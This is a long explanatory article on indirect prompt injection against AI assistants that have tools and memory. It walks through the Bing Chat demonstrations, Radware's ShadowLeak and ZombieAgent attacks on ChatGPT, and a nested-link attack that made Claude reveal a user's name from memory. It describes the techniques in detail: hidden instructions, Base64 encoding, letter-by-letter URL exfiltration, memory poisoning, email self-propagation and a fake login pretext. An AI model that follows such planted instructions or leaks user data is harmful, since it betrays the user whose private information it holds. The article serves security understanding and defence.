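# What injected instructions can do when a language model can read user history, send web requests and run code

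## How injected instructions reach an assistant with tools

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell these models connected to search engines, the user's mail, files and calendar, machines that run code, and stores of facts from earlier conversations. An assistant is the language model together with the tools, memory and data that an operator (the company or developer who runs the service) has connected to it.

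An assistant with tools reads a lot of text that its user did not write. For example, it has to read the user's email to summarize it, and anyone who knows the address can send a message. That message can contain an instruction to the model, and the model may follow it while it has access to the user's data and acts with the user's permissions. This is called indirect prompt injection. Researchers have used it to leak private data and to trigger actions in connected accounts, and some website owners already use it to try to get their pages cited.

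### One request, step by step

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary example to explain the problem, in which a user asks an assistant to summarize today's unread mail and draft a reply to each message.

Software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next output. It contains the operator's instructions, anything the assistant has stored in memory about this user, the user's message, and a description of each available tool. Each tool description is also text, giving the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and a list of the arguments it takes. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's software inserts these descriptions into the system message, the text that sets up the model before the user's message.

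The model reads all this and writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the call would name the mail search and ask for unread messages from today. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Separate software, often belonging to the developer who built the assistant, runs the search and collects the messages. Anthropic can run web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, in which case the model may search and read several times before any reply leaves the company's systems.

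Next the software adds the text of the emails to the context, which already contains the tool descriptions, the user's request and the model's tool call, and sends all of it back to the model. The model responds with another tool call or an answer, and the loop stops when its output contains no tool call.

He and colleagues put this into notation. Let Tᵤ be the user's task, Aᵢ the model's output at step i, and Oᵢ what the tools returned at that step. The context at step t is

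Hₜ = (Tᵤ, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

and the model draws its next output from a probability distribution π that depends on this context, Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ). An attacker who has sent the user an email has changed one tool result, Oₜ, into a doctored version, Oₜ′. The next context is therefore H′ₜ₊₁ instead of Hₜ₊₁, and the model may now produce a tool call that serves the attacker. The distribution π is the same throughout. Nobody broke into the model or altered the numbers that training had fixed in it. The attacker changed part of the input, and changing the input is how everyone controls a language model, its owner included.

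### Instructions and data in one stream

Developers label the parts of a conversation. In the format on which OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models, each message begins with a header naming its role, and OpenAI ranks the roles in case instructions conflict, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The text of an email returned by a mail search would have the lowest rank. But the full conversation is still one string. In OpenAI's example, a question about the weather in San Francisco, the string contains the system message, the tool descriptions, the question, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the returned temperature, in that order, with special markers between them. It ends where the model is to write the next part.

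Anthropic's interface puts tool calls and their results in the ordinary assistant and user messages instead of using a separate tool role. As Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows, the developer returns a tool result in a message whose role is "user", inside a block typed as a tool result.

Whatever the layout, the label is also input, and training determines how far the model acts on it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data together in a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments it reads), and it cannot reliably weigh an instruction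 by where it came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces this to models judging who is speaking by how the text sounds.

Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into writing something its maker forbids. A developer who confuses the two may dismiss prompt injection as a source of embarrassing answers, which are mostly the model maker's problem, even though the victim of an indirect injection is the user.

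### The Bing Chat demonstrations of 2023

Indirect prompt injection means putting instructions in untrusted content so that a model reading it follows them. Untrusted content is any text in the context that someone other than the user or operator could have written. The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023). Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves outside text, an attacker can place a prompt in data the model is likely to retrieve, and so steer an application they have no access to. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt.

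Their main target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft's Edge browser offered it in a sidebar, where users could let it read the open page. Greshake told Vice that Bing inserted some content from the open tab when the sidebar conversation began, so the user did not need to ask about the page. The team put its instructions in HTML comments, which browsers do not display, and then chatted with Bing as an ordinary user would.

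In one session, the hidden prompt instructed the model to find out the user's real name and to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but specified no tactics. A team member, playing the user, asked about tomorrow's weather. Bing answered, then asked about his plans for the day and his work. When it learned that he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community. The link's address ended in an access code made from the letters of the name, so following it would have sent the name to the site's owner. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration. Later attacks also use web addresses to carry data, but they need no conversation and sometimes no click.

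Other hidden prompts made Bing announce a fake gift card prize to collect login details, deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize, and include unlabelled advertising in its answers. When a hidden prompt instructed it to stop using *The New York Times*, Bing left the paper out of a news summary and, when asked why, searched for evidence that the paper had lost its credibility. The researchers also noticed that Microsoft's filter covered only the chat. Bing ended a session when a user typed in a known jailbreak prompt, but accepted the same kind of prompt from a web page.

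This work showed that the attack was possible and easy, but it gave little evidence of how often it would work. The researchers played the victims themselves and used local files to avoid endangering anyone. They did not measure success rates, though they report that their prompts often worked on the first try. They disclosed the findings to OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's hosting service, where the team had put its demonstration, which disabled that page but did not fix the underlying vulnerability.

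The more ambitious attacks ran on mock applications because no product the team could access had the necessary tools yet. In one, an email assistant read a poisoned message and forwarded it to everyone in the address book. In another, the model saved part of the injected text to its memory and followed the attacker's instructions again in a new session when the user asked about the last conversation. Real products soon gained such tools. When ChatGPT added plugins, the forerunners of today's connectors (links that let an assistant read or change another service), Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* described a test in which a web page read through one plugin triggered another, from the travel company Expedia. It booked nothing, because the user still had to choose a flight. By June 2025 Willison had listed fourteen data-theft findings against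 commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to its web-browsing version, Operator, in February 2025, plus three more from the preceding few weeks.

### What the attacker controls, and what stays hidden

The attacker in these cases controls text that the victim's assistant will come across, but never interacts with the assistant directly. Where that text appears matters.

Instructions on a web page take effect only if an assistant reads the page, though the page's owner can make that more likely by raising its search ranking. An attacker can send an email or calendar invitation directly to a chosen person. If the assistant reads it during normal use, the attack is zero-click, meaning the victim does nothing unusual. Shared files and code packages work in much the same way. In each case the text can be invisible to a human. It can also be short, because a one-line instruction to look up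 a certain keyword can bring in longer instructions from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues showed this with a comment hidden in a mock Wikipedia article.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for injected instructions. When a user adds a connector written by a stranger, the stranger's description of the tool enters the context before any tool has run. OpenAI's commercial models receive tool descriptions in the system message and its open models receive them in the developer message. OpenAI ranks both above user messages.

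A pre-filled link is an ordinary web link that opens an assistant with a prompt already written into the address. The 2023 paper describes an earlier version, in which the victim copies website text with a prompt inserted in it and pastes it into ChatGPT as part of a question. A pre-filled link removes the need to copy and paste. This route is hard to defend against because the attacker's words arrive in the user's own message box and are labelled as the user's, so a model that obeyed every role marker perfectly would still follow them. The analysis by He and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes an attacker who cannot modify the user's input. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that the security company Varonis found in Microsoft's Copilot. The chain combined malicious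 links with memory poisoning (planting an instruction or false fact in an assistant's memory so that it affects later answers). Microsoft has patched the flaws on its servers.

A realistic attacker, as He and colleagues define one, does not know how the assistant is built, which defenses are running or what the user will ask, and cannot watch the conversation. They have to write text that works across many requests and systems, and they learn that it worked only if something comes back. This definition probably slightly understates what attackers can learn, because most of these assistants are commercial products, and an attacker can open an account, connect a dummy mailbox and rehearse until something works. For stress tests, He and colleagues also define an adaptive attacker, who knows the task and the defense and can watch each attempt fail. Someone rehearsing on their own account falls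 between these two definitions.

The wording of injections has changed along with their targets. Early injections told the model to ignore its previous instructions, and many defenses now catch that phrase. An example from He and colleagues contains no such command, and it got past PromptArmor, an injection detector. It describes a company procedure that requires someone to collect the messages from every Slack channel after a new colleague joins and send them to an outside address for audit.

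### The user's task and the attacker's task

Researchers who measure these attacks distinguish the user's task, which is what the person asked for, from the attacker's task, which is what the injected text asks for. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is the standard test bed built on this distinction, with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated offices, banks, travel sites and chat workspaces. A later account, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), counts over 900 pairings of a user task with an attacker's task and describes the procedure. The attacker's text is placed where a stranger's text would naturally appear, in the body of an email or the contents of a file. After the run, a fixed program checks whether the money moved or the email went out in the simulated world, so no one has to judge the model's prose. Both tasks can succeed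 in the same run, so a user can't tell from a good summary whether the attack also succeeded.

An attack is harder to block when it needs the same tools as the user's task. If an assistant is summarizing mail and an injected message tells it to transfer money, the attack needs a payment tool that summarizing never requires. The operator can withhold that tool during the task, or have software reject any payment call, and the attack will fail however persuasive the message is. He et al. call this a control-flow attack because it needs a tool the user's task does not.

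Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize a document and publish the summary, and an attacker injects text instructing it to publish different content. The attacker needs only the tools the user has just authorized, and the list of calls looks normal because only the arguments have changed. Removing tools doesn't help against these data-flow attacks because it would also stop the user's work. The defender has to decide whether a particular recipient, sentence or address reflects what the user meant.

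Fetching a web page can send information as well as retrieve it, because the request goes to a server and its address can contain data. A user who asks for web research has authorized page fetches, and an attacker who wants the user's name may need just one more fetch with the name in the address.

Sometimes there is no way to say what the user meant. If a user tells an assistant to complete the to-do list in a file that a stranger can edit, the stranger can add items. He and colleagues exclude this case from their defense, which is reasonable because the user has handed over the decision. They include mixed cases, where the user hands over only part of it. For example, a user might ask the assistant to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it is not. The page is allowed to determine which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol is still an attack.

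### Capabilities and the lethal trifecta

What an injection can do depends on which tools the operator has connected. The last column of the table lists what the attacker needs besides the capability, which is usually where a defender can intervene.

| Capability | What it lets an attacker do | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search user data | Bring private mail, files, memory or past conversations into the context | A way to get the data out |
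| Send web requests | Carry data out in a web address; fetch further instructions | Data worth taking, and a reachable server |
| Run code | Read, pack and encode files; decode hidden instructions; upload data | A sandbox (the isolated computer where the code runs) with some network access |
| Call connected services | Send mail, change a calendar, move money, pass the injection to other people | Permission to act without the user's confirmation |
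| Write the answer | Recommend a product, hide a source, ask the user for personal details, display a link | A user who believes the answer or clicks |

The most widely used rule for reading such a table is Willison's lethal trifecta. An assistant is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. Each of the three is fairly harmless alone, and each is a reason people want an assistant. Users overlook the outward channel, which can be as simple as loading an image from a server or showing a link for the user to click. A single connector can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector, which could read public issue reports that anyone may file, read the user's private code, and propose a public code change containing what it had found.

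The rule also explains how companies repair these flaws. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases on his list, usually by blocking the route by which attackers got data out. The model could still receive and follow injected instructions, so the fix works only until someone finds another route. It also does little for users who connect tools from several makers, because no single vendor sees the combination.

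The trifecta covers only data theft, but an attacker may want something else. Deleting a calendar or sending a payment does harm even if no secret leaves the account, which is why Meta's Rule of Two, a design rule from late 2025, covers changing things as well as communicating outward. An attacker who wants only to bias an answer needs even less. The attack that made Bing disparage *The New York Times* used no private data and sent nothing out. It needed only a page for the model to read and a user to read the reply. The defense by He and colleagues checks tool calls, and they exclude such text-only manipulation from its scope because it involves none. People are already trying this kind of manipulation. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1.2 billion web addresses for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* and found one site with 540 pages that direct any model reading them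 to treat the page as the authority on its subject, trust no other source, and cite it.

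## ChatGPT with access to email: data leaked through web addresses

In 2025 the security company Radware found two ways to make ChatGPT leak the contents of a user's mailbox, which it named ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent. Both began with text from a stranger and sent the data out through web addresses that ChatGPT opened. ZombieAgent bypassed the fix OpenAI had made after ShadowLeak. OpenAI has since fixed both.

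### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading web pages and documents, then writes a report with sources. OpenAI launched it in February 2025. When a user connects it to Gmail, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private mail, messages from strangers, and a browser that can contact any server.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that begins with an email made to look like routine personnel business. Its HTML contains instructions in tiny type or in white text on a white background. The same inbox holds a genuine HR message with an employee's name and home address. Later the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's mail and check every source on the company's process for new employees. The agent reads both messages, adds the name and home address from the genuine one to the end of a web address given in the attacker's email,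 and opens it. The request goes to the attacker's server, which records it and the data it contains. ChatGPT doesn't ask for confirmation or display anything unusual.

Radware's early attempts failed, including a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address and versions that presented the transfer as the user's own request. When given a suspicious address, the agent searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools and learned that it had a browser function that could request a page directly. ChatGPT also displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped them see where each attempt failed. When the email named the browser function, the agent sometimes tried to use it, but the request often failed. Because OpenAI's restrictions were inconsistent, Radware added an instruction to keep trying that attributed the failures to the internet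 connection. More requests then got through, but some did not contain the personal data.

The attack finally worked when the instructions told the agent to convert the data to Base64 first, supposedly for security. Base64 rewrites data using a standard set of 64 characters, and anyone can reverse it, so it protects nothing. Radware thinks the model converted the data before passing the request to the software that opens pages, so that software received a harmless-looking string instead of a name and a street. This is an inference, since only OpenAI knows what its software checked, but it fits the earlier failures.

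The rest of the email used tricks that fraudsters use on office workers. It claimed that the agent had full authorization, gave the attacker's server an official-sounding purpose, and warned that the report would be deficient if the agent skipped this step. It also included a worked example of the data the agent should send. It did not tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions.

Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes much of the same email, without naming Radware, and reports a 50% success rate with the same user request. Neither company gives the number of trials. Radware had several working variants and sent OpenAI an improved one the day after its first report, so the two figures may describe different emails or different versions of the product. Both figures probably overstate the attack's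 effectiveness somewhat, because asking an agent to check every source encourages it to open the attacker's link. The difference between the two rates matters little to an attacker, who can easily send the email to more people.

Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on September 3. Radware published its findings on September 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

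### Why the victim's network does not see the leak

Companies try to stop data theft by monitoring their own equipment. A web gateway inspects requests as they leave the office network, and software on each laptop looks for suspicious activity. These tools could detect earlier attacks on assistants because the victim's own browser sent out the stolen data. The attacks made the assistant put an image in its answer, with the data in the image's address, and the browser requested that address when it tried to display the image.

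In ShadowLeak, the victim's browser connects only to ChatGPT. OpenAI's servers collect the mail through the Gmail connector and also open the attacker's web address. The employer sees an employee using ChatGPT, which it may well have approved. The request that carries the data never crosses the employer's network, so even a very strict gateway cannot block it.

OpenAI could have stopped the request. Since December 2023, it had used a check called url_safe to limit which image addresses ChatGPT would load. But Radware found no comparable limit on the pages that Deep Research opened on its own, so the attacker could choose any destination.

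Companies can strip invisible text from incoming email before an assistant reads it. Radware, which sells protection for agents, recommends this but rates it far less effective against this attack than monitoring the agent's actions and comparing them with the user's request. Cleaning email would also leave other sources unprotected. Radware expects the same attack to work through shared documents, calendar invitations, chat messages and GitHub files, because Deep Research can read all of them.

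### A ban on editing addresses, and the way round it

According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI's first fix was to stop ChatGPT from modifying web addresses. ChatGPT would open an address exactly as it found it, even when told to add something. The attacker writes the email before knowing the secret, so an address in that email can't contain it. If ChatGPT can't add the secret to the address, the request shouldn't reveal it.

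But ChatGPT could still choose which addresses to open. The ZombieAgent email supplied a separate address on the attacker's server for each letter, each digit and the space. It told ChatGPT to find the private data, put it in lowercase, and open the matching address for each character in turn. To leak the surname Reed, ChatGPT would open the pages for r, e, e and d. The ban would not block these addresses, because each is exactly as the attacker wrote it, and the attacker could read the name from the server's log.

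Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had already publicly described this trick of using one address per letter in 2023, as he recalls in his post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* had also listed a static address for each character as one way to get data out of ChatGPT despite its restrictions on links.

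Radware reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 2025, through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack four days later. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16, more than eleven weeks after the report. Radware published its account on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

### Four forms of ZombieAgent

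Radware built four attacks around these flaws. The zero-click attack resembles ShadowLeak but does not need Deep Research. The attacker sends an email containing instructions. When the user later asks ChatGPT to do anything with Gmail, ChatGPT reads the inbox and follows those instructions before the user sees an answer.

In the second form, the instructions are in a file, and the attack starts when the user shares that file with ChatGPT. Radware counts this as a one-click attack. With both forms, Radware also tried sending the data out through images in the user's browser, but found that method less reliable and easier to block.

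The third form persists after the conversation ends, because it uses ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had anticipated this and set two limits. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, it could not use memory in the same chat, so it could not save an instruction from an email to memory. ChatGPT also could not open an attacker's web address that it had read from memory.

Radware found that the first limit stopped ChatGPT from using memory after a connector, but not from reading memory first and using a connector afterwards. Instructions in a shared file could also make ChatGPT write to memory, because no connector was involved. The attacker used such a file to plant two rules in memory. The first was to look up an email with a certain subject line whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. The first rule contained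 no web addresses, only a pointer to an email that did, which probably explains why the second limit did not stop it. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered each question, even in a new chat.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey that sorts prompt injections by the stages of a malware attack, calls this "retrieval-independent persistence". The planted rule takes effect whatever the user asks about, whereas a poisoned document in a company's files has no effect until a question leads the model to retrieve it. A planted memory can also do harm without leaking data. Radware altered a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave harmful medical advice. The same access would let someone store an entry that promotes a company.

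The fourth form spreads by email. The message contains instructions for ChatGPT to collect recent email addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which automatically mails the same message to each address. ChatGPT doesn't need permission to send mail, because the server does that. The attack only works on a new victim who has connected ChatGPT to a mailbox and asks it to do something there, which would slow the spread a good deal. Radware demonstrated the technique but gave no figures on how far it could spread.

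Attackers got ChatGPT to follow their instructions using the access it already had. Radware doesn't describe them obtaining a password or login, but some coverage overstated the attack. TechRadar's headline, *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, suggests that they gained control of the account. The persistent form also required the victim to share a file once, so it was not zero-click.

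### How much a choice of address can carry

A choice among N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits of information. With 26 letters, ten digits and a space, N is 37, so each request carries

log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits.

A string of 40 characters, long enough for a name and a street address, therefore takes 40 requests to send and carries about 208 bits. ShadowLeak could send the whole string in a single request. The ban on editing addresses made leaking data much slower, but still possible.

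The attacker also has to recover the order of the characters. Requests can arrive out of sequence, and a cache can answer the second of two identical requests with a saved copy of the page, so the attacker receives "Reed" as "Red". Radware solved both problems by preparing a separate address for each character at each position, which lets the attacker sort the logged requests by position. With 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, each position needs 37 addresses. A block of 40 characters therefore needs 1,480 addresses, of which ChatGPT opens 40.

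An attacker could also leak data faster by preparing one address for each pair of characters. This would take 37² = 1,369 addresses, and 40 characters could then be sent as 20 pairs.

| What each address stands for | Addresses to prepare | Requests for 40 characters | Must requests arrive in order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character | 37 | 40 | Yes |
| One character at one position | 1,480 | 40 | No |
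| Two characters | 1,369 | 20 | Yes |
| Two characters at one position | 27,380 | 20 | No |

A long list of addresses has drawbacks. Writing out 1,480 addresses of about 50 characters each takes about 74,000 characters, which would make a strange email even if most of it were invisible. The model also has to pick the right address dozens of times in a row. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested splitting a secret over several requests, using a system in which an assistant automatically previews links. Injected instructions caused an outward request with a probability of about 0.89, and splitting the secret reduced the study's leak measure, Leak@1, by 73%. But splitting defeats a filter that checks requests one at a time, because a request for the letter r reveals nothing private by itself.

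An attacker can learn some secrets from a single web request. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether an inbox contains a job offer or a cancer diagnosis, is one bit, so the attacker needs only two prepared addresses, one for each answer. An attacker who prepares an address for each of a thousand companies can learn from one request which of them employs the victim.

### OpenAI's address check

Since the December fix, ChatGPT opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat, according to CCStartup's *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack as a vicious cycle* (2026). OpenAI explained the general rule six weeks after the fix in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) and an accompanying technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

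OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that finds and records public web pages like a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to open an address on its own, software compares the full address with those the crawler has recorded. ChatGPT opens the address if it matches one of them. Otherwise, the software either has ChatGPT try a different website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. An address that was already public before the conversation, and independently of it, is unlikely to contain something the user said in it.

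OpenAI gives two reasons for rejecting a simpler defense, a list of trusted sites. A strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. Trusted sites also often redirect visitors, so a link can start on an approved site and end on the attacker's. Tenable (2025), a security company, had already got past OpenAI's older url_safe check because it always allowed addresses on bing.com. Rehberger also got past the check, and in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* he sent a user's past chats and memories to an outside server. He says OpenAI blocked that route around August 2025.

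The new check would have stopped ShadowLeak, because no crawler could have recorded an address that ended in one employee's encoded details. It also stops ZombieAgent as Radware built it, provided the crawler had never recorded the addresses for the individual letters. OpenAI says the check guarantees only that an agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself, not that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. OpenAI adds that most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it gives no figures.

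Even the one guarantee has a gap, which Rehberger notes that OpenAI's own paper points out. The crawler records ordinary websites, and an attacker can own one. A blog of any size probably already has 36 recorded pages, enough for the letters and digits, and the injected text only has to assign a page to each character. Every address passes the check because it is public. A larger site could supply thousands of pages, so each request could carry more bits. An attacker can no longer invent addresses, but the calculation for the 37 symbols still applies to anyone with enough recorded pages.

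Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes so that a second visit sends no request. Either measure would stop the simplest version of the attack at the first repeated character. The version that uses a separate address for each position would still work because it never repeats an address, but the attacker would need 1,480 recorded pages instead of 37 for a 40-character secret. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already limits repeat visits.

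The warning leaves the decision to the user, who would not recognize a home address in a Base64 string. Rehberger also believes that ChatGPT treats any web address in a user's own message as safe for that chat. If so, web addresses that arrive in pasted text or through a pre-filled link might skip the check.

The check also protects only products that use it. OpenAI's apps for Mac and iPhone at first lacked the url_safe check, and Rehberger expects that some OpenAI developers will not know about the new check. The security company PromptArmor described a leak through OpenAI's website for developers. In its example, another company's software blocks a malicious answer and flags the conversation for review. A developer then opens the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, which loads the image in the blocked answer and so sends the stolen data to the attacker.

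More recent tests of ChatGPT are encouraging, though small. *The Framing Gap* (August 2026) tried to make ChatGPT leak confidential data through injected instructions and failed in all 48 valid trials. The model leaked in up to 100% of trials when accessed directly through OpenAI's developer interface. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they do not credit the address check or any other particular defense.

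Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic closed a similar letter-by-letter leak in Claude by stopping its page-fetching tool from following links found in pages it had fetched. OpenAI now offers a Lockdown Mode that limits outbound requests.

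## Claude with access to past conversations: a name spelled out in links

Radware's attacks on ChatGPT targeted the user's mailbox. An assistant can also hold private data without a connector, because many keep a record of what their users have told them. In *The Memory Heist*, the developer Ayush Paul (2026) showed that a web page could get Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to reveal his name, employer and home city, which it had from earlier chats. Claude revealed them by following links that spelled them out one letter at a time. Anthropic has since closed that route.

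### How past conversations enter the context

The Claude app gives Claude access to a user's past conversations in two ways. Once a day, the app condenses recent conversations into a few paragraphs about the user, which it adds to the context of every new conversation. Claude can also search the full history for something specific with a tool called conversation_search.

The summary is easier to steal than the searchable history because it is already in the context when Claude opens a malicious page. Claude can give away the user's name without looking anything up. To steal a fact that the summary leaves out, the injected text also has to get Claude to search the history for the right thing, but a search can reach much more than the summary contains. An operator could switch off the search tool while Claude browses, but the summary would still be in the context, even for a request that doesn't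 need it, such as when a coffee shop opens.

People usually tell an assistant about themselves in pieces, mentioning their job in one chat, a family quarrel in another and a medical appointment in a third. No single message would be much use to a stranger, but Paul thinks the collected history is detailed enough to blackmail or impersonate someone, or to answer the security questions that protect their other accounts.

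Claude can also work out facts that the user never wrote down. In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb reports that Claude inferred Paul's home city from the name of a high school hackathon, so Paul could have searched his chats for the city and found nothing to delete.

Anthropic tries to keep the most dangerous material out of memory. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* quotes part of Claude's instructions for editing memory, which forbid it to store information such as passwords, credit card numbers and social security numbers. An employer or home city is unlike these examples, but a bank may well ask for one to confirm a caller's identity.

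### A ban on addresses that Claude writes itself

Paul wanted an attack that would work on an ordinary account, without connectors, code execution or experimental settings. He chose web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to read web pages. It can't submit forms or upload files, so an attacker could send stolen data only in the address of a requested page.

Anthropic had anticipated this. Its developer guide, *Web fetch tool*, explains that Claude may not construct addresses and can open only those that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result. A ShadowLeak-style instruction to add someone's details to the end of an address would therefore fail however it was worded, because ordinary software outside the model enforces the rule.

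Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, thought the ban protected well against common data-theft attacks but noticed two weak points. Developers often paste untrusted text, such as an email, into what the software counts as the user's message, and the ban also exempts addresses returned by the developer's own tools. He then tested the consumer app, found the same limits, and concluded that an attacker couldn't use the tool there to get data out, which Paul disproved ten months later.

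Anthropic had been more cautious, warning in its guide that some risk remained wherever Claude handled untrusted text alongside sensitive data. It advised worried developers to turn the tool off, restrict it to sites they knew to be safe, or limit the number of pages it could open, which was unlimited by default.

### How links became a keyboard

Paul set up a website that logged every request. He first asked Claude to open an address on the site that ended in his own name, but the request failed because that address had not appeared in the conversation. He then worked out that web_fetch also accepted any link on a page it had already fetched, in addition to addresses from the user or from a search. Claude needed this permission to click through a website, but the website's owner decides which links are on it.

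Paul made a home page with one link for each letter and asked Claude to go to the first letter of his name, and Claude opened the page for A. He then added links from that page to AA, AB, AC and so on, and gave each of those pages its own full set of links. When he asked Claude to spell out his name, it followed the links until the address ended in "ayush-paul", ten requests after the home page.

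Twenty-six letters and a hyphen can form 27¹⁰ strings of ten characters, or about 206 trillion, so nobody could write all these pages in advance. Paul's server generated each page only when Claude requested it, so spelling his name took eleven pages, including the home page.

The site received one character per request, as in ZombieAgent, but nesting the links removed two difficulties that Radware had to work around. Each address contained everything Claude had spelled so far, so the requests could arrive in any order and the longest address gave the whole name. Anthropic's tool saves pages to avoid fetching the same address twice, but this didn't interfere with double letters because each letter led to a new address.

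OpenAI's address check would probably have stopped most of this, because its crawler could have recorded only a small fraction of the 206 trillion pages. Anthropic's rule required only that the address had already appeared in the conversation, so an attacker's server could generate a new address, send it to Claude as a link, and receive a request for it a moment later.

### The fake login step

So far Paul had openly asked Claude to spell his name. A victim would not do that, so the page had to give Claude a reason to spell it. Simple injections worked unreliably, and Claude was suspicious of a story about a loyalty scheme.

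Paul then disguised the site as a coffee shop's, protected by Cloudflare, a company that screens visitors for many websites. On the page, he claimed that Cloudflare now admitted AI assistants if they identified their user. He also claimed that, because of the limits on web_fetch, Claude would have to find its user in a directory, letter by letter.

This probably worked because much of it was true or nearly true. Cloudflare does block automated visitors, and websites do require people to log in. Claude was acting for somebody and couldn't fill in a form. Spelling a name through links is a very odd way to log in, but the page presented it as a workaround for a real restriction. The request for the data was open, and the page had no text telling Claude to disregard its instructions.

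Paul's server showed the login page only to Claude. A program that requests a web page usually identifies itself in a line of text called the user agent, and the server checked for the name Claude-User, which Claude's includes. A suspicious user who opened the same address in a browser would have found nothing wrong, even in the page's source code, which is where Greshake and colleagues had hidden their instructions for Bing in an earlier attack. Website owners can also use the user agent legitimately, to keep assistants out. A Cloudflare setting had blocked Claude from Paul's own site until he noticed and changed it.

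The victim only had to give Claude the site's address and ask about the coffee shop, or ask a question that led the search tool to return the site. Claude then spelled out the victim's name, employer and home city, and Paul says nothing in the conversation suggested that anything had happened.

Paul attacked his own account, which shows that the attack could work but not how often it would have worked with other people's data. Embrace The Red describes a different attack, which tried to plant false information in Claude's memory and succeeded in five of ten runs on Claude Opus 4.7. In all ten runs, the model either noted a possible injection or questioned whether it should store the information. Ten runs of a different attack can't establish a success rate for Paul's, but the model can evidently recognize an injection and still follow it.

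Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes a reproduction of the attack on the lab's own test assistant. The lab added digits to the links and had the assistant spell out an API key, a kind of password that one program uses to log in to another. Requests arrived one to two seconds apart, so a 40-character key would take about a minute. The test confirms that nested links can carry a random string as well as a name. It is poor evidence that the pretext persuades models, because the lab had configured its assistant to follow instructions on web pages and complete any verification step. In the lab's sample output, the assistant also gave the user a clue to the attack by saying that the site seemed to be a security check and not a real coffee shop.

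### Anthropic's fix and what it costs

Anthropic stopped web_fetch from opening links that it finds in fetched pages, according to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. Claude can still open addresses that the user types or a search returns. Anthropic did not pay Paul a bounty for reporting the flaw, saying it had already identified the problem internally. Outsiders can't verify this, but if it is true, Anthropic knew about the flaw and had not fixed it by the time Paul found it.

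The fix makes Claude worse at browsing. It can no longer follow links from a manual's table of contents to the right chapter, or from the first page of a list to the second. The user has to paste in each address, or Claude has to find the page through a search, which fails if the search engine doesn't list it. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for an assistant that has a summary of its user in every conversation, but people who use Claude mainly for research will notice the difference.

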